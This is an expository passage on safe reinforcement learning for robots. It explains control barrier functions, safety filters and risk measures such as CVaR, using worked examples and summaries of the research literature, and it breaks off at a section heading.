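# Risk signals and control barrier functions in safe reinforcement learning

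## Reinforcement learning, barrier functions and the safety filter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (for example, a mobile robot's position and speed), takes an action, and receives the next state and a number called the reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. Training changes the policy to raise the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted. A value function gives the expected return. V(s) is the expected return if the agent starts in state s and follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Many algorithms learn an estimate of one of these functions, called the critic, and use it to improve the policy,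 called the actor.

Errors do more harm on a physical robot than in a simulator. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024) attribute the danger to exploration. An agent that only repeats what has worked so far can get stuck with mediocre behaviour, so it has to try actions whose results it does not know, and some of those are unsafe. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to limit the harm. One of its tools, the control barrier function, comes from control theory. It is a function of the state that defines a safe set and limits how fast the system may approach the set's boundary. Another tool is the risk signal, a computed or learned number that represents how likely or how severe a failure is from the current state or action.

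### Why a limit on average cost permits a collision

The usual way to write safety into the learning problem is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model of states, actions and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a second number at each step, a cost c, and keeps it apart from the reward. In the formulation that *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives, the agent maximises its expected return subject to a ceiling d on expected cumulative cost:

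E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

where γ is the discount factor.

Suppose a collision costs 1 and ends the episode, everything else costs 0, and there is no discounting. The left-hand side is then the probability of a collision in an episode. With d = 0.05, a policy that crashes in one episode out of twenty satisfies the constraint. If a riskier shortcut past the obstacle earns more reward, the best policy under this constraint will take it often enough to raise the collision probability to 0.05.

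Averaging costs over time hides failures because low costs at one step can offset excess costs at another, as *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) notes. Averaging over episodes hides them too. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out that the constraint aggregates over starting states and trajectories, so single trajectories can break the limit even under an optimal policy that satisfies the constraint. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) makes the same distinction between a policy with low expected violation and one with no violation at any step.

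In theory, setting d to zero closes the gap, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is practically always zero. But *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) calls strict satisfaction at every step impractical in a random environment, where the cost of a single step may follow a distribution with no upper bound. Even where zero cost is attainable, the constraint applies to the policy that training should end with, so it does not stop the agent from hitting the wall during training.

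### The barrier condition

A control barrier function applies to each single step instead. Let h be a smooth function of the state x, and let the safe set be all states with h(x) ≥ 0, so that h = 0 is the boundary. For a robot near a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. The set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines safety as the forward invariance of this set.

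The mathematics is older than the robots. In the 1940s Nagumo proved that, for a system without control inputs and under a mild regularity condition, a set is forward invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every point of its boundary. As a recipe for control this leaves a gap, because the condition demands nothing of the system until it has reached the edge. Early control versions went too far the other way and required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, which would forbid a robot ten metres from a wall to take one step towards it. The modern condition lies between the two:

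dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α (alpha) is the decay rate, in units of one over time. Far from the boundary, h is large and the system may approach quickly. The permitted speed of approach falls as h shrinks, and at h = 0 the condition becomes Nagumo's. So h(t) never falls below h(0)e^(−αt), a curve that approaches zero and never crosses it. A smaller α makes the curve flatter and keeps the system further from the boundary for longer.

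The general theory allows any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero in place of the product αh. Ames and colleagues show that, in this general form, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient for compact (closed and bounded) safe sets, so if some controller keeps the system in the set, h meets the condition for some such function. This result does not extend to every constant α an engineer might fix in advance, and a small α rules out some safe actions.

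Reinforcement learning proceeds in steps of length Δt, so it needs a discrete version:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − αΔt) · h(present state), with αΔt between 0 and 1

After k steps, h is at least (1 − αΔt)^k times its starting value. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) describes this exponentially falling lower bound. When αΔt = 1, the condition requires only that the next state be safe. Notation varies considerably. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, use α for the whole factor 1 − αΔt, so a larger α in their formulas is more cautious.

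The two versions are close relatives but not identical. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, worked out the difference for a robot whose velocity is the control input. If a controller meets the continuous condition and a simulator applies it in steps, and the trajectory stays in a bounded region, then

h after k steps ≥ (1 − αΔt)^k · h(0) − μ/(αΔt)

where μ is the largest error that comes from treating h as a straight line within one step. That error shrinks faster than Δt, so the last term vanishes as the steps get shorter, and Yang and colleagues consider the steps of typical physics simulators (0.01 seconds or less) short enough. The bound covers the sampled instants and not what happens between them.

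### The filter, and a robot facing a wall

The barrier condition tells a safe action from an unsafe one. A safety filter uses it to correct the policy. The policy proposes a nominal action u_nom, and the filter looks for the nearest action that meets the condition. For a system of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, in which the action enters linearly, the filter solves this problem at every step:

minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖² over u

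subject to ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −αh(x)

The left side of the constraint is dh/dt, expanded with the chain rule. Because the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in u, this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve fast enough for real-time control. The solution is the action the agent executes.

With one constraint and no limits on u, the filter has a closed-form solution. If the nominal action already meets the constraint, the filter returns it unchanged. Otherwise it shifts the action in the direction that raises dh/dt most, just far enough for the constraint to hold with equality. Yang and colleagues use this closed form because they train in 4,096 simulated environments at once, where a numerical optimisation at every step would be slow. They also keep the continuous-time constraint because the discrete-time one, which contains h evaluated at the next state,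 may not be convex in the action, as Cosner and colleagues point out. The problem would then no longer be a quadratic program.

For example, a robot moves along a line at distance h from a wall, and its action u is its velocity, negative towards the wall. Then dh/dt = u, and the constraint is u ≥ −αh. When h = 2 m and α = 1 per second, this gives u ≥ −2 m/s. If the policy proposes u = −3 m/s, the filter returns the nearest permitted action, −2 m/s. With α = 0.5 per second, the constraint is u ≥ −1 m/s and the filter returns −1 m/s. A proposal of −0.8 m/s would pass unchanged in both cases.

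If the policy goes on proposing −3 m/s, the robot slows down as it gets closer:

| | Executed velocity at 2 m | Distance after 1 s | Distance after 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | −3 m/s | collision at 0.67 s | – |
| α = 1 per second | −2 m/s | 0.74 m | 0.27 m |
| α = 0.5 per second | −1 m/s | 1.21 m | 0.74 m |

With α = 1 and steps of 0.1 seconds, the first step covers 0.2 m and leaves 1.8 m, which is (1 − 0.1) times the original 2 m. The straight-line error is zero because the wall is flat. αΔt must also stay at or below 1. With a step of 1.5 seconds it would be 1.5, and holding −2 m/s for that long would cover 3 m, which is past the wall.

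### The other meaning of "barrier"

Numerical optimisation also uses barrier functions, which are easy to confuse with control barrier functions. To minimise an objective subject to h ≥ 0, this method replaces the constraint with a penalty that grows without limit near the boundary, such as 1/h or −log h, multiplied by a weight w. For example, a robot that should stand as close to a wall as possible could minimise h + w/h, where h is its distance from the wall in metres. The minimum is at h = √w, which is 20 cm for w = 0.04 and 1 cm for w = 0.0001. The weight therefore determines where the robot ends up, and the penalty distorts the objective everywhere, even where there is no danger.

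A control barrier function constrains the rate of change of h, and it modifies the action only when the constraint would otherwise be violated. It adds no term to the objective.

In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) start from the logarithmic and inverse penalties of optimisation, which are also called barriers, and ask how fast such a function may grow along a trajectory if the system is to stay inside the safe set. They distinguish reciprocal barriers, which go to infinity at the boundary of the set, from zeroing barriers, which go to zero there, like the distance to the wall. Zeroing barriers have become the usual choice, partly because they still have a value outside the safe set. Some reward terms in reinforcement learning are called barriers too, but they behave more like the penalties because a policy can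 trade them against other rewards.

### What the guarantee assumes

The filter guarantees safety under certain conditions, which the robot on a line meets easily. The robot must start inside the safe set, and the controller must vary smoothly enough with the state for the equations of motion to have a unique solution. Most difficulties come from three further conditions.

The filter requires a model of the dynamics because it computes dh/dt from f and g. If either is wrong, the real system may violate the condition that the filter enforces on the model. Guerrier and colleagues list this dependence on a model among the main limitations of barrier methods in reinforcement learning.

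The barrier must be valid, meaning that in every safe state some available action satisfies the condition. Distance to the wall is valid only because the robot can change its velocity at will. If the robot instead had to brake at no more than 2 m/s² and approached at 3 m/s, it would need 2.25 m to stop. At 2 m from the wall, the distance would still be positive, but a collision would be certain. In the 2019 paper, Ames and colleagues choose an evasive manoeuvre, here full braking, and let h be the smallest distance the robot would reach while carrying it out. In this state h is 2 − 2.25 = −0.25 m, which correctly marks the state as unsafe. They also extend the condition to higher derivatives, because acceleration does not appear in the first derivative of distance. For a complicated robot a valid h can be hard to write down, and Guerrier and colleagues add that nobody knows in advance how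 large the largest safe set is.

Finally, a permitted action has to exist at the moment of decision. A single wall never causes a conflict for a robot that can stop, but two people approaching from opposite sides may, if one constraint requires at least 0.5 m/s to the right and the other at least 0.5 m/s to the left. The quadratic program is then infeasible, meaning it has no solution, and the guarantee no longer applies.

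Uncertainty weakens all three. The harm from small errors is sometimes limited, because the barrier condition pushes the system back toward the safe set. Outside the set h is negative, so dh/dt ≥ −αh forces h to rise. A robot at h = −0.1 m with α = 1 must move back at 0.1 m/s or faster. This helps if the boundary is a lane marking, but if it is a wall, the robot has already hit it. If the error has a known maximum, the designer can tighten the constraint to allow for the worst case, as in the robust methods that *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

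Many noise models, including the Gaussian, put no limit on the size of a disturbance. Cosner and colleagues note that under unbounded disturbances, a system that runs forever will leave any bounded set with probability 1, because eventually a single disturbance will be large enough to push it out. A safety guarantee for such a system can therefore only give a probability of staying safe for a limited time.

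Moving obstacles raise the same problem inside the constraint. If the wall is replaced by a person who stands still, the filter's −2 m/s is safe. If the person steps towards the robot at 1 m/s, the same action gives dh/dt = −3, below the permitted −2. When the robot cannot predict which will happen, dh/dt is random, so *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats the barrier condition as a statement that holds with some probability. A risk signal helps decide how high that probability must be and how to weigh a near miss against a crash.

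### Four places for a risk signal

The signal can enter at four points, and each changes a different part of the machinery.

1. In the learner's objective, the agent can limit the average cost of its worst outcomes instead of the average over all outcomes, while the barrier stays as it is.
2. In the barrier constraint, the filter can require that dh/dt + αh be non-negative on average over the worst fraction β (beta) of cases, which is how Wang and colleagues handle the uncertain motion of obstacles.
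3. As a risk level that the agent chooses, the policy can output β itself along with its nominal action, and so be cautious in a dense crowd and quicker in an open space.
4. In a reward computed from the barrier, the agent can lose reward whenever its nominal action breaks the barrier condition, as in the training method of Yang and colleagues.

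## What a risk signal measures

Each of these four places needs a single number that summarizes the distribution of possible outcomes, and the choice of number determines which dangers the agent can respond to. A signal may measure only how often failures happen, or also how severe they are. The agent's uncertainty about its surroundings is a separate quantity and needs its own signal.

### One delivery trip in numbers

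Suppose a delivery robot completes 90% of its trips without damage (cost 0), scrapes something on 9% (cost 10), and crashes on 1% (cost 100). The table gives the common risk signals for this distribution, and for the same robot when the cost of a crash is raised to 1,000. Coherent measures obey four consistency rules from finance.

| Signal | Crash costs 100 | Crash costs 1,000 | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
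| Probability of a crash | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |
| Mean | 1.9 | 10.9 | yes |
| Standard deviation | 10.3 | 99.4 | no |
| Value at risk, worst 5% | 10 | 10 | no |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 28 | 208 | yes |
| Entropic measure, θ = 0.01 | 2.6 | 540 | no |
| Entropic measure, θ = 0.05 | 18.6 | 908 | no |
| Entropic value at risk, worst 5% | 77 | 768 | yes |

*Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021) gives the probability of a crash as one of several possible safety constraints. This probability does not measure how severe a crash would be, so the second column repeats the first.

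The variance is the mean squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Both treat a trip whose cost is far below the mean as just as risky as one whose cost is equally far above it.

Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile: the smallest z such that the cost exceeds z with probability at most β. Here 10% of trips cost more than 0 and 1% cost more than 10, so the 5% value at risk is 10. It stays at 10 however large the cost of a crash becomes. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) object to chance constraints, which cap the probability of exceeding a threshold, for the same reason in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* They consider such a cap suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not for costs that vary in size.

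CVaR averages the worst fraction β. The worst 5% of trips consist of the 1% that end in a crash and another 4% that end in a scrape, so

CVaR = (0.01 · 100 + 0.04 · 10) / 0.05 = 28

An equivalent formula, which Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, give for rewards, reads as follows for a cost Z:

CVaR = minimum over ξ of ξ + E[max(Z − ξ, 0)] / β

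At ξ = 10, this again gives 10 + 0.9/0.05 = 28. The second form suits learning because the agent can estimate the expectation by averaging over samples and adjust ξ along with its other parameters.

The entropic measure is (1/θ) · log E[exp(θZ)]. The exponential magnifies large costs, and the parameter θ controls how much. The measure is close to the mean plus θ/2 times the variance when θ is near zero, and it approaches the worst case as θ grows. Between these extremes it depends heavily on θ, as the two rows in the table show, and θ has no simple interpretation like "the worst 5%". The entropic value at risk uses a parameter β that does have one. It adds log(1/β)/θ to the entropic measure and takes the smallest result over all positive θ. *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) presents it as a way to address a limitation of CVaR, which does not depend on how losses below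 the value-at-risk threshold are distributed.

Every signal that depends on the tail is hard to estimate from experience. The robot has a 37% chance of never crashing in 100 trips. If it doesn't crash, its estimate of the 5% CVaR will be at most 10, when the true value is 28. A critic that learns the whole distribution of returns, like Zhang and Weng's, makes these signals easy to compute, but its training data must still include the rare outcomes.

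### Which measures are coherent

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, introduced the term for measures that satisfy four properties. Majumdar and Pavone carried the idea over to robots. They imagine an agency that demands a deposit from the owner, large enough to cover what the robot may cost:

- Monotonicity: if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
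- Translation invariance: a fixed extra fee raises the deposit by exactly that fee.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.

Variance violates monotonicity, and so does the sum of the mean and the variance. For the delivery robot, this sum is 107.3. A robot that crashes on every trip has a mean of 100 and a variance of zero, so its sum is 100. An agent that minimises the sum would prefer the certain crash. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) finds that the mean-variance criterion satisfies translation invariance but none of the other properties.

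Value at risk can violate subadditivity, meaning that the combined risk can exceed the sum of the separate risks. If we consider the worst 1.5% of trips instead of the worst 5%, one delivery robot still has a value at risk of 10, because it crashes on only 1% of trips. With two independent robots, the probability that at least one crashes is 1.99%. This is above 1.5%, so their joint value at risk jumps to 100, although their separate values add up to only 20. CVaR satisfies subadditivity in this example, since it is 102 for the pair and 70 for each robot, or 140 in total.

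Finance researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Subadditivity re-examined* argues from theory and simulations that value at risk is subadditive in most practical applications, and that coherence alone does not justify choosing a more complicated measure. This argument applies even to the delivery robots, since at the 5% level the pair has a value at risk of 10 and the violation disappears. The second column of the table shows a better reason to prefer CVaR for a robot. Value at risk does not change when a crash becomes ten times as costly, so it is of little use to an agent that has to choose between a scrape and a crash.

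The entropic measure is not positively homogeneous. If every cost doubles, its value at θ = 0.01 rises from 2.6 to 8.0, rather than to 5.3. *RASR* (2022) classes the measure as convex but not coherent. Because the choice of θ depends on the unit of cost, anyone who rescales the costs has to rescale θ by the inverse factor, which is inconvenient but a less serious fault than preferring a guaranteed crash.

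### Levels and signs

"CVaR at level 0.95" can mean the average of the worst 95% of outcomes or of the worst 5%. For the delivery robot, those averages are 2.0 and 28. In Majumdar and Pavone's formulas the level is the tail fraction, as β is here, but Benyamine and colleagues use it for the complement. *Learning Risk-aware Costmaps for Traversability in Challenging Environments* (2021) also assigns more risk to a higher level, while in *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* a level near 0 is the most cautious. The safest way to tell which end of a paper's scale is risk-neutral is to find the level at which the measure equals the mean.

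The other common mistake is a sign error. The bad tail of a cost is its upper end, and the bad tail of a return is its lower end. If a programmer passes the delivery costs to a function written for returns, it averages the lowest-cost 5% of trips and gives 0. Negating both the input and the output corrects this, because the CVaR of a cost Z is minus the return-CVaR of −Z. *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* mixes the two conventions. It defines CVaR for a cost but writes the most cautious limit as the essential infimum, which for a cost is the best outcome.

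*Learning Risk-aware Costmaps for Traversability in Challenging Environments* defines CVaR as the mean cost, given that the cost is at or above the value at risk. This common shortcut is correct for a continuous distribution, but it can be wrong when costs take only a few fixed values, as collision costs often do. In the delivery example, it averages over the 10% of trips that cost 10 or more and gives 19 instead of 28.

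### Learning the probability of failure

An agent can use the collision cost from the constrained decision process to learn the probability of failure, much as it learns any other value function. A network trained to predict this probability is called a safety critic.

Discounting makes a critic that predicts failure understate distant danger. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a certain crash 100 steps ahead counts as 0.37 rather than 1. If the critic instead predicts the probability of reaching a goal without failing, discounting understates that probability and makes the agent too cautious. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared discounted estimates of this probability with its true value and found that a compensation factor made the estimates much less conservative.

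Labels are another difficulty. A trajectory that ends in a crash gives clear examples of risky behaviour, but one that ends without a crash does not prove that its actions were safe. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, avoided the problem by never asking for safe examples. Their classifier F learns to tell state-action pairs that led to an unsafe state from pairs drawn at random from all experience. If y = 1 marks pairs that lead to failure, Bayes' theorem gives

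P(y = 1 | s, a) = F / (1 − F)

An output of 1/3 therefore means a risk of 0.5, and an output of 0.5 means certain failure. An output above 0.5 would give a probability above 1, so Zhang and Guo rescale the output to lie between 0 and 0.5.

They stopped a training trajectory early once its predicted risk passed 0.9, and at every step they reduced the agent's reward in proportion to the risk. To decide how large this penalty must be, they assumed that risk rises linearly along every trajectory that ends in failure. If risk starts at zero and the crash comes at step 100, the trajectory is stopped at about step 90. The assumption is plausible for a walking robot that slowly loses balance, but much less so for one that rounds a corner and meets a person.

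Zhang and Guo tested the method on four simulated robots, with three random seeds each, and counted a fall as a violation. Relative to its returns, the method had far fewer violations than two model-free methods. Compared with SMBPO, which plans with an ensemble of learned models, it did slightly worse on two robots and better on the other two, though three seeds are few for such close comparisons. The definition covers every pair on a trajectory that leads to failure, but the algorithm stores only the pair at which the violation occurred, so its positive examples show only the last step before a fall.

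Later work kept the learned critic but changed what it predicts. The critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) estimates the probability of a violation for an option, a sequence of actions that the agent commits to as a unit. On the larger of two driving maps, learning this critic during training cut cumulative violations by 87% and 83% compared with the only two baselines that reliably solved the task. With a critic trained beforehand, violations were close to zero, so most of the remaining violations came from having to learn the critic during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) replaces the probability with a value whose sign and size indicate whether the system will stay safe over the next H steps. A safety filter can then use this value as a learned h.

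### When the agent does not know the model

A crash probability of 0.01 may be an estimate from thousands of trips or a guess made before the robot has made any. Uncertainty about the probability itself is epistemic, meaning that more data would reduce it, while the randomness that remains in a known environment is aleatoric. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, represents epistemic uncertainty separately, as uncertainty about the parameters of the decision process.

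One way to measure epistemic uncertainty is to train several models on the available data and use their disagreement as the signal. This fails when all the models make the same mistake. A Bayesian method keeps a probability distribution over possible models and updates it with every observation. Neither signal is enough alone to measure risk, because an action known to destroy the robot one time in ten is dangerous but has no epistemic uncertainty.

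*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) works out a Bayesian version in detail. For each state and action, the agent keeps a count for every possible next state, and the counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities. If the agent has 12 counts for moving as intended and 1 for each of four slips, it estimates the probability of each slip as 1/16, or 6.25%. With 96 counts instead of 12, the estimate falls to 1% and the agent is much more certain of it.

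From these beliefs the agent computes the probability of entering an unsafe state within m steps, assuming that it picks the safest-looking actions after the present one. It also approximates the variance of this estimate. An inequality due to Cantelli then turns the two into an upper bound that holds with confidence C:

risk bound = mean + √(variance · C / (1 − C))

Suppose a robot has one unsafe neighbouring cell, which it can enter only through one particular slip. With C = 0.9, the bound on the one-step risk is about 24% for the smaller set of counts and 4% for the larger. The agent may take any action whose bound is under a fixed limit. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest expected risk. C falls as the agent revisits a state, so the agent comes to rely on the mean alone.

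Mitta and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with a narrow bridge, where the agent slips on 4% of its moves. The table gives averages over ten agents.

| Initial belief about one given slip | Risk limit | Episodes | Entered an unsafe state | Crossed the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (uninformative) | 0.01 | 1,500 | 417.9 | 506.0 |
| 20% (uninformative) | 0.33 | 500 | 54.2 | 404.3 |
| 6.25% | 0.01 | 500 | 0.5 | 384.6 |
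| 1% (correct) | 0.01 | 500 | 14.4 | 407.4 |
| 1% (correct) | 0.0033 | 500 | 1.1 | 421.3 |
| Ordinary Q-learning with a penalty | – | 1,500 | 990.5 | 414.6 |

The agent had more accidents when its belief about the danger was correct than when the belief overstated the danger sixfold. The correct belief gave slips a low probability, so the limit of 0.01 allowed the agent to move right beside the unsafe cells. The more accurate signal therefore needed a stricter limit to achieve the same safety.

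The uninformative belief failed badly when combined with a strict limit. Near any unsafe cell, every action looked too risky, so the agent picked one at random. If nothing bad happened, that action then looked safest, and the agent kept repeating it. In one run, it stayed in place until it slipped. The convergence proof does not apply here because it requires the agent to visit every reachable state and action infinitely often, and a cautious agent deliberately avoids some of them.

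The prior also mattered more in a larger problem. When Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves, the agent with the middling prior and the limit of 0.01 crossed only 17.6 times in 500 episodes.

An agent can apply any of the measures from the delivery example to its uncertainty about the model, instead of using a confidence bound. For example, it can compute the expected return under each plausible model and then take the CVaR across models. This is difficult because reinforcement learning mostly relies on dynamic programming, which builds the value of a state from the values of the next states. Benyamine and colleagues prove that, among measures that depend only on the distribution of returns and respect monotonicity, dynamic programming works in general only for the mean, the worst case and the best case. CVaR requires a workaround, such as enlarging the state, using gradient descent directly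 on the objective, or nesting a separate risk measure inside each step. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds the risk measure into every update of the value function and adds an exploration bonus to make the agent less likely to get stuck. In its review of tail risk, *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) recommends measures that change over time, because a single static number describes only present conditions.

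### Survival as a long-run exponent

The entropic measure has an advantage in multi-step problems because the exponential of a sum is a product. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) use this in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* to turn the probability of staying safe into a risk-sensitive control problem.

Let d be the probability that the next state is safe, given the current state and action. Lin and colleagues define the cost of the step as c = log d. A step that is certainly safe has c = 0, and one with d = 0.99 has c of about −0.01. The name is confusing because the agent tries to maximize this "cost".

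Next, they construct an artificial process that never leaves the safe set. It has the same transitions as the real one, except that the unsafe ones are gone and the remaining probabilities are scaled up to sum to one. The exponential puts the missing probability back:

P(safe for n steps) = E*[ exp(c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ₋₁) ]

where E* is the average over the artificial process. The logarithm of this probability, divided by n, approaches a constant λ as n grows. This constant is the survival exponent, and Λ = exp(λ) is the long-run survival rate per step. If d is 0.99 everywhere, Λ is 0.99 and the chance of surviving 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%. With Λ = 0.999 it is 90% over 100 steps and falls to 37% over 1,000.

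The exponent treats all unsafe states alike, so a scrape counts as much as a crash. It also describes only the long run. A robot that starts next to a hazard has the same exponent as one that starts far away, although it may be much less likely to survive the first few steps.

A regular controller, which handles the task, acts together with an emergency controller. The emergency controller maximises the survival exponent for the worst possible choice by the regular controller. The regular controller minimises its average running cost as though the robot will survive forever, which gives more weight to next states with good long-term prospects.

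Lin and colleagues' learning algorithm, Q-SCC, runs at two speeds. The fast part learns the value of emergency actions. After each step, the learning target is zero if the robot has left the safe set. Otherwise, it is the value the emergency controller can achieve from the next state, divided by a fixed reference entry in the table. Averaged over many steps, these targets already include d, so the algorithm does not need to estimate d separately. The fast part also estimates the weights for the regular controller. The slow part learns the task with ordinary average-cost Q-learning. Its step sizes shrink faster, so the safety values can be treated as settled while it learns.

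They prove that the emergency values converge with probability 1 and that the reference entry converges to the best achievable Λ. The conditions are demanding:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and under every policy the robot can get from any safe state to any other without leaving the safe set.
- No action in a safe state leads to certain failure.
- The agent keeps trying every combination of state and actions at a positive rate, including the dangerous ones.
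- The updates satisfy certain bounds. For the regular controller, Lin and colleagues assume outright that the values stay bounded.

If, in addition, every safe state has an emergency action that keeps the robot safe whatever the regular controller does, the limiting policy never leaves the safe set. Lin and colleagues claim this only for the exact limit, without exploration, so the guarantee does not cover training or a policy trained for a finite time. Q-SCC replaces a stored emergency action only if another is better by more than a margin, so a slightly unsafe action can remain unless the margin is small enough.

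The experiments compare Q-SCC with RCRL and RESPO, two methods that also aim to keep every state safe, on two tasks. GridWorld is a 5 × 5 grid with three hazardous cells and random slips. In CarGoal, a simulated car must get past a row of hazards, and the task is reduced to 169 safe states and one unsafe state. Each method was trained with 100 random seeds, for 150,000 steps in GridWorld and 300,000 in CarGoal. In the final evaluation, which allowed 60 decisions without exploration, Q-SCC had a violation probability of exactly zero in both tasks. RCRL and RESPO reached the goal less often and had high violation probabilities.

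These results depend heavily on the options given to the emergency controller. In both tasks it chooses between Normal and Shield, and Shield blocks every move into a hazard. The best achievable Λ is therefore 1, and Q-SCC only has to learn that Shield is the safe option. The other methods also had Shield and did not learn to use it reliably, which counts in favour of Q-SCC. But the tests do not measure how well the exponent ranks actions when all of them carry some risk, which is when a graded signal would be most useful. CarGoal also violates the first condition of the proof, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, because some of its safe states cannot be reached from others.

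In one sentence of their introduction, Lin and colleagues say that control-theoretic methods, including barrier functions, produce "conservative feasible sets" because they require writing down a Lyapunov function (a related tool for proving stability) in advance. They do not measure this conservatism, since neither RCRL nor RESPO filters actions through a barrier. Just before this claim, they describe barrier functions as a high penalty near unsafe states, which fits the penalties used in numerical optimisation better than the condition dh/dt ≥ −αh.

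The charge of conservativeness may still be right, since a small α rules out some safe actions. But Shield has a similar drawback. In GridWorld it lowers the chance of moving as intended from 0.7 to 0.6, and in cells with no hazard nearby the survival exponent doesn't favor the faster mode. To measure conservativeness, Lin and colleagues would have to run a barrier filter on the same grid and compare how long each method takes to reach the goal at the same violation rate.

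## Putting risk in the learner's objective and keeping the barrier fixed

A safety filter treats all permitted actions alike. Suppose the delivery robot can satisfy the barrier condition in both a crowded corridor and a longer, empty one. The filter gives it no reason to prefer either, although the crowded corridor may produce more of the rare, very bad trips. A learner that minimises CVaR takes those trips into account. But CVaR puts no limit on any single step, and the learner will choose a policy that occasionally crashes if avoiding those crashes would make the other bad trips sufficiently worse.

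In this design, a risk-sensitive objective shapes the learner's distribution of returns, and a fixed barrier filter enforces limits at each step. An engineer can check the filter without knowing anything about the policy, because the barrier condition applies to the executed action whatever the policy proposed. The policy can therefore be a large neural network that nobody fully understands, and retraining it does not invalidate the safety proof. If the learner misestimates the tail of the return distribution, the agent performs worse but stays within its limits.

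The learner's risk is harder to separate from the filter. The filter changes what happens to the agent, so any tail risk an engineer measures is that of the learner and filter together. If someone lowers α, the filter's proof still holds, but the CVaR has to be measured again.

### How a critic learns the tail

A distributional critic can learn the quantiles of the return by penalising overestimates and underestimates unequally. To learn the 5% quantile, training moves the estimate down with weight 0.95 for every observed return below it, and up with weight 0.05 for every return above it. The estimate settles where 5% of returns lie below it. For the delivery robot, whose return is minus its cost, this is −10.

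Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a critic for simulated walking robots. For a given state and action, their network turns random noise into 51 samples of the return. Each training target is the observed reward plus a discounted sample of the return from the next state. The critic sorts its samples and compares each one with every target, using the unequal weights for that sample's rank. The loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so a single extreme return doesn't dominate an update.

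Singh and colleagues use CVaR when the policy learns from the critic. They average the worst fraction β of the samples, compute how this average would change with the action, and adjust the policy's parameters to raise it. Ordinary training would use the average of all 51 samples instead. The risk level in their paper is 1 − β, so 0 is the risk-neutral setting.

The experiments covered three walking and running tasks, with noise added to the motor commands and five random seeds. On one task, every risk-averse policy beat the risk-neutral one at all noise levels. On the other two, the best settings were β = 0.9 and β = 0.5, respectively. Both are mild levels of caution, and the experiments had no barrier. A much smaller β would have left the algorithm with too few samples. It rounds down, so the worst 5% of 51 samples is only two samples, and the worst 1% is none.

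### Giving the policy a risk estimate as an observation

A designer can also give the policy the risk estimate as an extra observation. This does not affect the filter's guarantee, because the filter corrects whatever action the policy outputs. But the observation alone does not train the policy to avoid risk. If the objective is still the mean return, the policy will learn to use the estimate to raise that mean, which may involve taking more risk.

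If the policy already observes the full state, a risk estimate computed from that state adds no information, though it may save the network from learning the same function again. The estimate helps more when it summarises something the policy cannot see, such as how little data the agent has about its present surroundings. The designer also has to account for the observation changing meaning whenever the critic is updated.

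With a CVaR objective for a whole episode, the policy needs the running cost as an input, even when the robot's surroundings are fully visible. Suppose only total costs above 10 count towards the tail, and the robot must choose between a certain cost of 5 and a 10% chance of a cost of 20. If it has had no costs so far, the certain option is better, because it produces no excess and the gamble produces an average excess of 1. If it has already had a cost of 10, the averages are 5 and 2, so the gamble is better. The robot may be in exactly the same place both times, so its location isn't enough to determine the better choice. Adding the running cost is an instance of the enlarged state that Benyamine and colleagues list among the workarounds for CVaR.

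### Tail-Safe's learner

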